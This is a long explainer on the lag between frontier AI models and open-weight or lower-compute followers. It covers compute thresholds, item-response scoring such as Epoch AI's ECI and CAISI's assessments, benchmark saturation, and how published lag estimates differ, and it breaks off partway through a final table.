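# How long it takes models trained with far less compute to match frontier AI models

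## What the lag is and why people measure it

When a company releases an AI model that outperforms every earlier one, other developers usually match it some months later, often with far less computing power. Researchers measure this delay, called the lag, to learn how long a new capability stays with the few organisations that can afford the largest training runs. The lag also matters to regulators, because some of their rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation.

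Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly additions and multiplications, used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that Llama 2-13B, which Meta released four months later, took 1.6 × 10²³, less than a hundredth as much. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an expert review on the law blog Inside Privacy.

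A frontier model is the most capable model publicly known at a given date. The definition is limited to publicly known models because laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest systems, and outsiders cannot test those. Most frontier models have been closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's own service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, most often the percentage of correct answers.

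### A worked example

Suppose developers release the five models below, all scored on a single scale where higher means more capable. The models and their numbers are invented.

| Model | Release | Access | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | January 2024 | closed | 1.5 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ | 60 |
| Birch | November 2024 | closed | 3 trillion | 2 × 10²⁶ | 75 |
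| Cedar | November 2024 | open-weight | 600 billion | 4 × 10²⁴ | 60 |
| Dogwood | May 2025 | open-weight | 12 billion | 2 × 10²⁴ | 60 |
| Elm | September 2025 | closed | 60 billion | 8 × 10²³ | 60 |

Alder sets the frontier in January 2024 with a score of 60. Ten months later, Cedar becomes the first open-weight model to reach that score, so the lag of open-weight models at 60 is ten months. Birch comes out in the same month as Cedar and scores 75, so the score gap between the frontier and open-weight models is then 15 points. The compute ratio is the earlier model's training compute divided by that of the later model that matches its score. For Alder and Cedar, it is 4 × 10²⁵ divided by 4 × 10²⁴, or 10.

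The model that Cedar matches led the field ten months earlier, so it would be wrong to say that Cedar matches the current frontier with a tenth of the compute. Birch used 50 times as much compute as Cedar, but that ratio doesn't measure a saving, because Cedar does not match Birch.

A short lag can also coincide with a sizeable score gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an online tracker, uses the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

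### Three groups of followers

Open weights, few parameters and little training compute are separate properties, and each defines its own group of followers with its own lag. Writers often treat them as one. Even *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a careful paper on what capability scores mean, combines them in the phrase "smaller, cheaper open-weight models". In the invented example, open-weight models reach Alder's level after ten months, models with fewer than 20 billion parameters after 16 (Dogwood), and models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP after 20 (Elm).

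A developer can choose to make a model of any size open-weight. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced as an open-weight model in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than the 1.8 trillion usually attributed to the original GPT-4. Few people could run Kimi K3 on their own equipment.

The number of parameters largely determines what hardware is needed to run a model, but it is a poor guide to training compute, which also depends on how much text the model learns from. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A small model trained on a lot of data can therefore use more compute than a large one trained on little. In Epoch AI's database, training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice as much as Meta's Llama 2-70B, which has five times as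 many parameters. Epoch AI's index *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight language models had risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022, which widens the discrepancy between model size and training compute.

Training compute determines who could have made the model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines catch-up as the time between someone first reaching a capability with some amount of compute and someone being able to reach it with a given smaller amount. It distinguishes this from efficiency at the frontier, which is how much further the leaders would get from better algorithms alone. Followers can improve faster than that because they know the goal is attainable and can train on text written by a stronger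 model.

A lag measured for one of these groups does not apply to the others. Published figures for open-weight models mostly fall between three months and a year. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on a single high-end gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Two months later it estimated that the best open-weight models of any size were about three months behind on average. The two studies used different scores and periods, so method may explain part of the difference. Neither study shows when models trained with little compute catch up, which would require sorting models by training FLOP.

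### Looking back and looking forward

The lag can be defined looking backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. yaroslavvb's tracker calculates it as D − T for an open-weight model released on date D with score S, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more. Both dates are in the past, so anyone with the scores can check the result.

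The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. For Cedar's developers in November 2024, that frontier is 75. The frontier rose from 60 to 75 in ten months, or 1.5 points a month. If open-weight models improve at the same rate, they will reach 75 in September 2025, and the two lags will be equal. At one point a month, they will reach it in February 2026, five months later. The table doesn't show which rate to assume.

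Real forecasts are no steadier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared the two countries' best models after the announcement of Kimi K3. The backward-looking lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score built from many benchmarks. For the forward-looking lag, the pseudonymous author extended a trend line to the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The line reached that level in March 2027, eleven months after the model's release, with a 90% band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The forecast also depends on the index. Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 when the author extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis index, but never did on the ECI. The author gives reasons for preferring the ECI, but the data don't settle whether Chinese models will overtake American ones,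 since the answer changes with the index.

The people who most need to know the lag need the forward-looking one, which can be measured only after the match has happened, when it is too late to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities appear in models that anyone can run without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) therefore had to measure the lag backwards. AISI noted that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

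### Rules tied to a fixed amount of compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and hence systemic risk, when its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or reasonably foreseeing it, and heavier duties follow. Legislators chose compute partly because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

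A fixed threshold like this becomes outdated in two ways. First, spending on training grows, so more models exceed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably do so within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and governments had urged one. Second, the compute needed for any given capability falls, so models below the threshold begin to match the capabilities of the first regulated models. In the invented example, Alder is above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Cedar gets the same score with well under that amount.

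This has already happened. The first version of GPT-4, trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scores about 126 on the ECI. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, scores 133 and was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap a little, but on the central estimates, a model below the presumption's compute threshold had passed one above it within 21 months. Another model may have done so sooner, so 21 months is an upper limit on the lag for models below the threshold.

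How much this matters depends on the capability. Fogelson and colleagues point out that for some dangerous uses, such as guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon, most of the harm may become possible once a model passes a certain level. Further progress at the frontier would not then make the older capability any safer once others have it.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

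Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that cheaper training need not erode the leaders' position. They start with the fall in the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips delivered more operations per dollar and better algorithms needed fewer operations for the same result.

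In their model, a developer spends *i* dollars, the function H turns dollars into FLOP, and the function A turns FLOP into performance, so performance is A(H(*i*)). Over time, both functions yield more for the same input. The spending needed to reach a given level of performance therefore falls, which is the access effect. The performance that a given level of spending buys also rises, which is the performance effect. The same improvement in chips or algorithms produces both effects, so whatever lets a small developer reach last year's frontier also lets a large developer go beyond this year's.

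Pilz and colleagues trace how a hypothetical Capability X reaches three kinds of developer: large investors who push the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little. The large investors get X first, then the companies, and the individuals last. By that time, the large investors' models perform well above the level X requires, and the investors have probably found other capabilities that nobody else has.

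In the simplest form of their argument, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone's spending stays constant, that all developers share equally in efficiency gains, and that each uses only the models it trains. They then relax these assumptions. The leaders' spending has grown fast, from about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported figure of no more than $100 million for GPT-4, and the leaders have become secretive about their methods. Both changes widen their lead. Open-weight releases narrow it. When Meta published the parameters of Llama 2, people who could never have paid to train the model got its capabilities immediately. A group that trains its own models on a small budget may therefore lag much further behind than a group that downloads open-weight models.

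The paper makes one important exception, for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been right more than 99% of the time since the early 2000s. The leaders in that field have almost no room to improve, so everyone else catches up.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect the leaders' advantage to fade much more generally. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). They measure performance by loss, the error a language model makes in predicting text, which falls by less with each further increase in compute. On these figures, the leader's advantage in loss peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero. Their data on real models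 only partly support this. The gap between the best models and those in a fixed price band narrowed, but the gap looked constant or growing when they sorted models by parameter count, which they call a very rough proxy for training compute.

Fogelson and colleagues, a team that includes all three of those authors, have since made the claim more precise. On any score with an upper limit, such as a percentage of correct answers, the difference between the two developers must eventually vanish. On a score without a limit, the difference persists unless the score grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute). They illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks that the code is correct after every few hours' worth of work and will eventually hardly notice which model wrote it, while the other wants to hand over ever longer tasks and will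 keep paying for frontier models.

The lag can behave quite differently from the score gap discussed so far. Under Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates, the frugal developer's effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gains in efficiency) rises about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. After ten years, the frugal developer has as much effective compute as the leader had a little after year five, so the lag has grown to almost five years. By then, the difference in loss has fallen to less than half its peak.

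## Putting models on one capability scale, and how saturated benchmarks hide a gap

To say when a later model caught up with an earlier one, a researcher has to score both on the same scale. If that scale is a single benchmark, the measured lag depends heavily on which benchmark is used. Before 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 6 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 20 months on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

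A single benchmark also has a short useful life, because its questions cover a limited range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's far newer o1 and o3 would probably both score nearly 100% on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. A benchmark is saturated once the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years, so tracking a lag for longer than that requires switching benchmarks.

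### Estimating ability and difficulty together

School examiners have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different papers. Item response theory (IRT) solves it by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the right and wrong answers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses the simplest version. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model gets the question right is

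p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. CAISI observes only the results, so it estimates the abilities and difficulties that fit them best. For this assessment, it used 35 models and 15 benchmarks.

Models can be placed on the same scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests. Suppose model A gets 50% on a medium test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. Model B gets 88% on the medium test, which puts it two units above A. B also gets 50% on a hard test, so the hard test is two units more difficult than the medium one. Model C has taken only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above that test's difficulty. C is therefore three units above A, even though A and C have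 no test in common.

CAISI publishes abilities in points. As in chess ratings, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10. The odds are p / (1 − p), which equals e^(θ − δ) in this formula. Since e^2.3 is about 10, 400 points correspond to about 2.3 units of θ, so one unit is about 174 points.

A gain of 400 points raises a model's chance of answering correctly from 9% to 50% on a hard question, from 50% to 91% on a medium one, and from 91% to 99% on an easy one. The same gain therefore adds 41 percentage points to the score on the hard and medium questions but only 8 on the easy one.

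### A slope for each benchmark

CAISI's formula assumes that every question separates models equally sharply. The ECI drops that assumption and works with whole benchmarks instead of single questions. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A steep slope means that scores rise quickly as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI fits all three quantities at once, with a Bayesian method that yields a range of plausible values for each. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

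Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes an ECI increase of about 35 points for WeirdML and about 13 for ARC-AGI.

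These figures help explain why benchmarks saturate so quickly. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the frontier crosses the useful range of ARC-AGI in about 11 months and the useful range of WeirdML in two and a half years.

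Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, from which the organisation currently computes scores for 264 models. Before the fit, it rescales raw multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. Where it knows that some questions are faulty, it also rescales so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. This second correction can be large, since 43% of the problems in the main tiers of FrontierMath's first version turned out to contain errors.

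### How a ceiling produces a false match

Under CAISI's formula, the odds that a model with ability 4 answers a question correctly are e times (about 2.7 times) those of a model with ability 3, whatever the question.

| Test difficulty | Ability 4 | Ability 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 3.5 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |

The difference on the easy test is small enough that it can be hidden by chance. If each test has 100 questions, the weaker model will tie with or beat the stronger one about one time in six on the easy test, but that should happen less than once in a thousand attempts on the harder test.

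Researchers often use a looser standard and treat two models as level when the difference between their scores is not statistically significant. By that standard, they would report a match between the same two models about four times in five on the easy test and about one time in twenty on the harder one. Anyone who dates catch-up by the first match will therefore tend to date it too early on a saturated test.

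Adding questions makes a benchmark more precise, but it takes a great many of them when scores are near the ceiling. In Epoch AI's model, the standard deviation of a score is proportional to √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score, so random variation shrinks near the ceiling. But the score's response to a small change in capability is proportional to μ(1 − μ), which shrinks faster. Dividing the standard deviation by this response gives the uncertainty in a model's capability, which is about 3.6 times larger at a score of 98% than at 50% on the same benchmark.

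One unit of ability in the example equals about 5 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 12.5 on one as shallow as WeirdML. At 14 points a year, a false match of one unit would hide about four months of lag on the steep benchmark and almost eleven on the shallow one.

### GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on nine benchmarks

CAISI's July 2026 assessment shows the same pattern in real models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The table compares it with Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Scores are percentages with standard errors. The last column is Mythos Preview's lead, with a standard error that assumes the two models' errors are independent.

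| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 99.5 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.7 ± 1.0 | 2.2 ± 1.7 |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.0 ± 3.5 | −2.8 ± 3.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 1.5 ± 2.7 |
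| FrontierScience | science olympiad problems | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 8.5 ± 4.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing reported software faults | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 14.3 ± 2.4 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | hacking challenges | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 26.3 ± 4.0 |
| ExploitBench | building working exploits | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 35.8 ± 1.4 |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 38.4 ± 5.1 |

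GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both score above 90% on GPQA Diamond and the three mathematics tests, and chance could account for the differences. GLM-5.2 is slightly ahead on one of the four tests. On ExploitBench and PortBench, Mythos Preview's lead is between 7 and 25 times its standard error. Someone who saw only the first four rows could conclude that an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview in two months.

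The mathematics scores are also sensitive to small choices in testing. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a stated level of confidence. Without it, scores on these tests were 5–10% lower, which is more than the difference between the two models.

Contamination, meaning that benchmark questions or close copies of them were in a model's training data, is another possible reason for a tie on a public test. The secrecy of the questions may therefore explain part of the gap on PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself and keeps private, but the table isn't enough to tell. GLM-5.2 is also far behind on ExploitBench and CTF Archive, and secrecy can't explain those gaps because both benchmarks are public.

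Difficulty is a better explanation, though the harder tests also cover different subjects. All four near-ties are on question-and-answer tests, while the widest gaps are on programming and hacking tasks that a model carries out step by step with tools. GLM-5.2 may be closer to the frontier in mathematics than in hacking, but only a harder mathematics test could show whether it is, because both models answer almost every question on the current ones correctly.

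GLM-5.2's apparent lag also depends on the benchmark. Citing standard coding benchmarks, Z.ai placed it roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, released in April and May 2026, which would be a lag of one or two months. But on PortBench, CAISI found it significantly less capable than Opus 4.6, released in February.

### Averages without a difficulty model

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of evaluation scores, with no model of difficulty. The current version uses nine evaluations, grouped into knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and each group counts for 25%. The weights of individual evaluations range from 5% for a test of questions about long PDF documents to 15% for FrontierCode, which tests models on making changes to open-source software.

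With this method, a gain of ten percentage points on a test with a 10% weight adds one point to the index, whether the score rises from 50% to 60% or from 85% to 95%. Under CAISI's formula, the first gain is worth about 70 points and the second about 210, because removing two thirds of the remaining errors takes a much better model.

Saturated tests also shrink the gap between models' average scores. Across the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table, GLM-5.2's unweighted average is 70.6 and Mythos Preview's is 84.5, a gap of 14 points. Without the four tests on which both models score above 90%, the gap is 25 points.

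Artificial Analysis deals with this by replacing tests. In January 2026, version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three tests that companies often cite in their marketing, VentureBeat reported. The top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three more tests with newer versions, removed one and changed the weights. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and raised the weight of held-out material from 20% to 40%. It keeps this material private so that developers cannot train on it. An August update to the models that grade the answers also raised scores slightly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

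These revisions keep the index useful for choosing between current models, but they interrupt the series of scores needed to measure lag. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models six points behind GPT-5.5 in April, 54 against 60. That gap isn't comparable with one from after June unless someone rescores the same models on the new version. An average is simple, though, and anyone can recompute it from the component scores. A model's result on a given version also doesn't depend on how other models did, except in one component based on comparisons between models.

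### Where the 2.7% gap between the United States and China comes from

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports a much smaller gap between the leading countries. It says the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The figure comes from the Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score.

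That percentage has no useful meaning, because ratings of this kind have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the percentage gap to 1.6% without changing any of the predicted votes. The difference in points is meaningful because, under the usual chess convention, a 39-point lead means that voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time, ignoring ties.

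A preference of 56% is a modest lead, but the votes are on whatever people happened to ask. If a question is easy enough for both models to answer well, the vote depends on style or chance, so the Arena can have a ceiling too. Stanford HAI also cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers who can test several variants of a model, or who have more data from the site, may rise in the rankings by adapting to the Arena.

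In March, the best open-weight model on the Arena was Z.ai's GLM-5, which was 49 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, a gap Stanford HAI gives as 3.4%. On the ECI, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 and GLM-5 scores 146.2, and their 90% intervals are more than five points apart. The frontier takes about seven and a half months to gain those 8.8 points. The Arena figures are good evidence of which answers people like, but they don't show that the gap in capability has closed.

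### What combined scores leave unsettled

IRT removes much of the distortion from saturated tests if the collection also includes tests that are hard enough for the best models. The difficulty of these harder tests is also the least certain. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet, so most of the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

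The measured lag still depends on which benchmarks the scale includes. On CAISI's overall scale, GLM-5.2 is level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months earlier. On a separate scale that CAISI built from hacking tests, GLM-5.2 is level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 scores 36 points below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but this is compatible with a four-month lag because the best closed models improved unusually fast at hacking in the spring of 2026.

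The ECI scores of 152.0 for GLM-5.2 and 153.3 for GPT-5.2 are consistent with CAISI's overall placing. But the two scales are only partly independent, since both use GPQA Diamond, SWE-Bench Verified, ExploitBench and problems from the OTIS mock mathematics exam. The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* acknowledges, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build a cybersecurity version.

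Both formulas also assume that one number is enough to describe a model. If that were strictly true, any two models would rank in the same order on every test, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores their fit predicted with the actual scores. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The predictions were good overall, explaining on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

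In CAISI's table, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are less than three points apart on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 is 22 points ahead on CTF Archive. Both benchmarks test hacking, yet no single measure of hacking ability can reproduce both results well.

A composite also has the faults of its components. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that if developers optimise for particular benchmarks, the ECI overestimates their models, and that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI limits that bias by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

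A model's ECI score can change without any new test of that model, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together and repeats the fit as data arrive. For example, the estimate for o1 in the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues converts to 141.2 on the present scale, using the same two reference models, whereas Epoch AI's data from September 2026 put it at 142.7. The switch to the Bayesian method may explain part of the change. At the current pace, the frontier takes more than a month to gain 1.5 points, so a difference of that size is a noticeable error when the lag is only a few months.

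The uncertainty within a single fit is larger. The 90% interval for GLM-5.2 runs from 150.2 to 154.0, or about three months of frontier progress.

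## Dating the match between open-weight and closed models

Even when models are scored on a shared scale, the estimated lag depends on how close two uncertain scores must be to count as a match. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. With the same scores and a stricter definition of catching up, the average was six months.

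### Epoch AI's procedure

Epoch AI calculated a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score up to that day and found the most recent date on which the overall record holder was not significantly better. The lag is the time from that date to the day in question.

Epoch AI tests significance with bootstrap samples. It draws results at random from its collection of benchmark scores and puts each one back before the next draw, so a sample contains some results several times and others not at all. It then fits the ECI to each sample, which gives every model a slightly different score. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a past record holder if it outscores that model in at least 5% of the samples.

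Epoch AI compares the two models within the same sample, so the test can detect smaller differences than the published uncertainty ranges suggest. In the May data, the range for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was 150.2 to 162.8. Part of that width probably comes from samples that raise or lower the scores of all the strongest models together, and these shared shifts cancel out when both scores come from one sample.

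On 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6. The first closed model to beat that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November 2025. Based on the central scores alone, the lag was 6.3 months.

Now suppose that Kimi K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in 20% of the samples, GPT-5.2 Pro in 15%, and GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, in 3%. These percentages are invented. Under the 5% rule, Kimi K2.6 has caught up with the first two models, and GPT-5.3 Codex is the first frontier model that is significantly better. The lag on the same day is then 3.7 months.

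The 5% rule favors open-weight models, since a closed model counts as ahead only if it wins more than 95% of the samples. If Epoch AI had fewer benchmark results, the scores would vary more from sample to sample, open-weight models would pass the 5% mark against more of the earlier closed models, and the measured lag would shrink even though the models hadn't changed. The four-month figure is therefore best read as a low estimate, and the six-month figure as a central one.

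Both averages also rest on limited evidence, because only a few open-weight models held the top position during the 148 days, among them DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6. If one of them had been released a few weeks earlier or later, the averages would have changed noticeably.

### Converting the score gap into months

Epoch AI also subtracted the best open-weight score from the best overall score on each day. The average score gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, the gap corresponds to

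8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months,

and the interval corresponds to between 6 and 9.4 months. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The central estimates of four and seven months for the same lag are inconsistent, mostly because of the 5% rule, which shortens the measured lag but doesn't change the score gap. Without the rule, the lag is six months instead of four. The frontier advances about 2.3 points in those two months, so on average Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as level with closed models that score a couple of points higher.

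The remaining month could be rounding, but the score gap also looks larger because the frontier rises in jumps. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, it was already 1.9 points above the level that Kimi K2.6 would later reach. A lag measured from that day starts at zero, while the score gap starts at 1.9 points, or about a month and a half of normal progress. Pauses between frontier releases have the opposite effect, because the lag keeps growing while the score gap stays constant.

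Converting a score gap into months also requires the right rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the frontier of models without step-by-step reasoning rose by 6 points a year. At that pace, a 7-point gap amounts to 14 months, but at the pace since September 2024 it amounts to six. A score gap averaged over both periods therefore can't be converted into a single number of months.

### Why Epoch AI's averages differ

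Epoch AI has published several estimates since 2024, and their headline figures are not directly comparable.

| Estimate | Period | Followers | What counts as a match | What the average covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | up to late 2024 | open models | equal score on a given benchmark | no single average | 5 to 22 months |
| October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | open-weight models | no significant difference in ECI | score levels | 3.5 months |
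| US-China series | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models | within one ECI point | days | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | January to May 2026 | open-weight models | ahead in at least 5% of samples | days | 4 months |
| May 2026, stricter rule | January to May 2026 | open-weight models | higher central score | days | 6 months |

TIME reported that Ben Cottier, who led the November 2024 study, summarized its range of lags as about one year. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

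Less than a year later, Epoch AI put the average lag at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The lower figure does not by itself show that open-weight models had sped up, because the second study begins in January 2023 and so includes the long wait for a match to GPT-4. Both studies date that match similarly. The second counts DeepSeek-V2 as the first match, after about 14 months, because its score of 125 was not significantly below GPT-4's 126. The date in the first study is two months later because it used Llama 3.1 405B instead.

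The average is short partly because of how Epoch AI calculated it. Epoch AI plotted the best overall score and the best open-weight score over time, then averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines across all the score levels that both had reached. A long wait is therefore weighted by the number of score points it covers, not by how long it lasted.

The average lag can differ depending on whether it is taken over score levels or over days. Suppose a closed model raises the frontier score from 120 to 122, and open-weight models match it 12 months later. On the same day, another closed model raises the frontier to 130, and open-weight models match that two months later. The average over score levels is (2 × 12 + 8 × 2) / 10 = 4 months. The average over days is 5.3 months, because the daily lag climbs from zero to 12 months during the first wait and only from zero to two months during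 the second.

For its US-China series, Epoch AI measured for each day how long ago the leading American model was last no more than one point ahead of the best Chinese one, then averaged the results. The average was seven months, and the maximum of 14 months came just before a Chinese model matched GPT-4 in May 2024. The one-point allowance equals two months of progress when the frontier rises by 6 points a year, but less than one month at 14 points a year, so the rule became stricter in practice as progress sped up.

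Epoch AI notes that the US-China gap closely resembles the gap between closed and open-weight models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The two gaps differed most in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, matched Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model. The open-weight lag briefly disappeared, but the best Chinese models were still behind. On current ECI scores, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was the first Chinese model to reach Llama's level, in September 2024, a week after OpenAI had raised the frontier by more than six points with o1-mini.

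The two most comparable figures are the seven months in the US-China series and the six months under the stricter rule in May 2026. Both average over days and rely mainly on central scores. They cover different groups and periods, though, so the one-month difference between them is weak evidence of a trend.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The table applies one rule to the whole period, using Epoch AI's scores from September 2026. It starts with GPT-4 and then lists each closed model that raised the record by at least two points over the previous entry. For each closed model, it also gives the first model with an equal or higher central score, chosen from Kimi K3 and the models marked as open-weight in Epoch AI's data.

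| Closed model | Release | ECI | First open-weight match | Release | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 2 |
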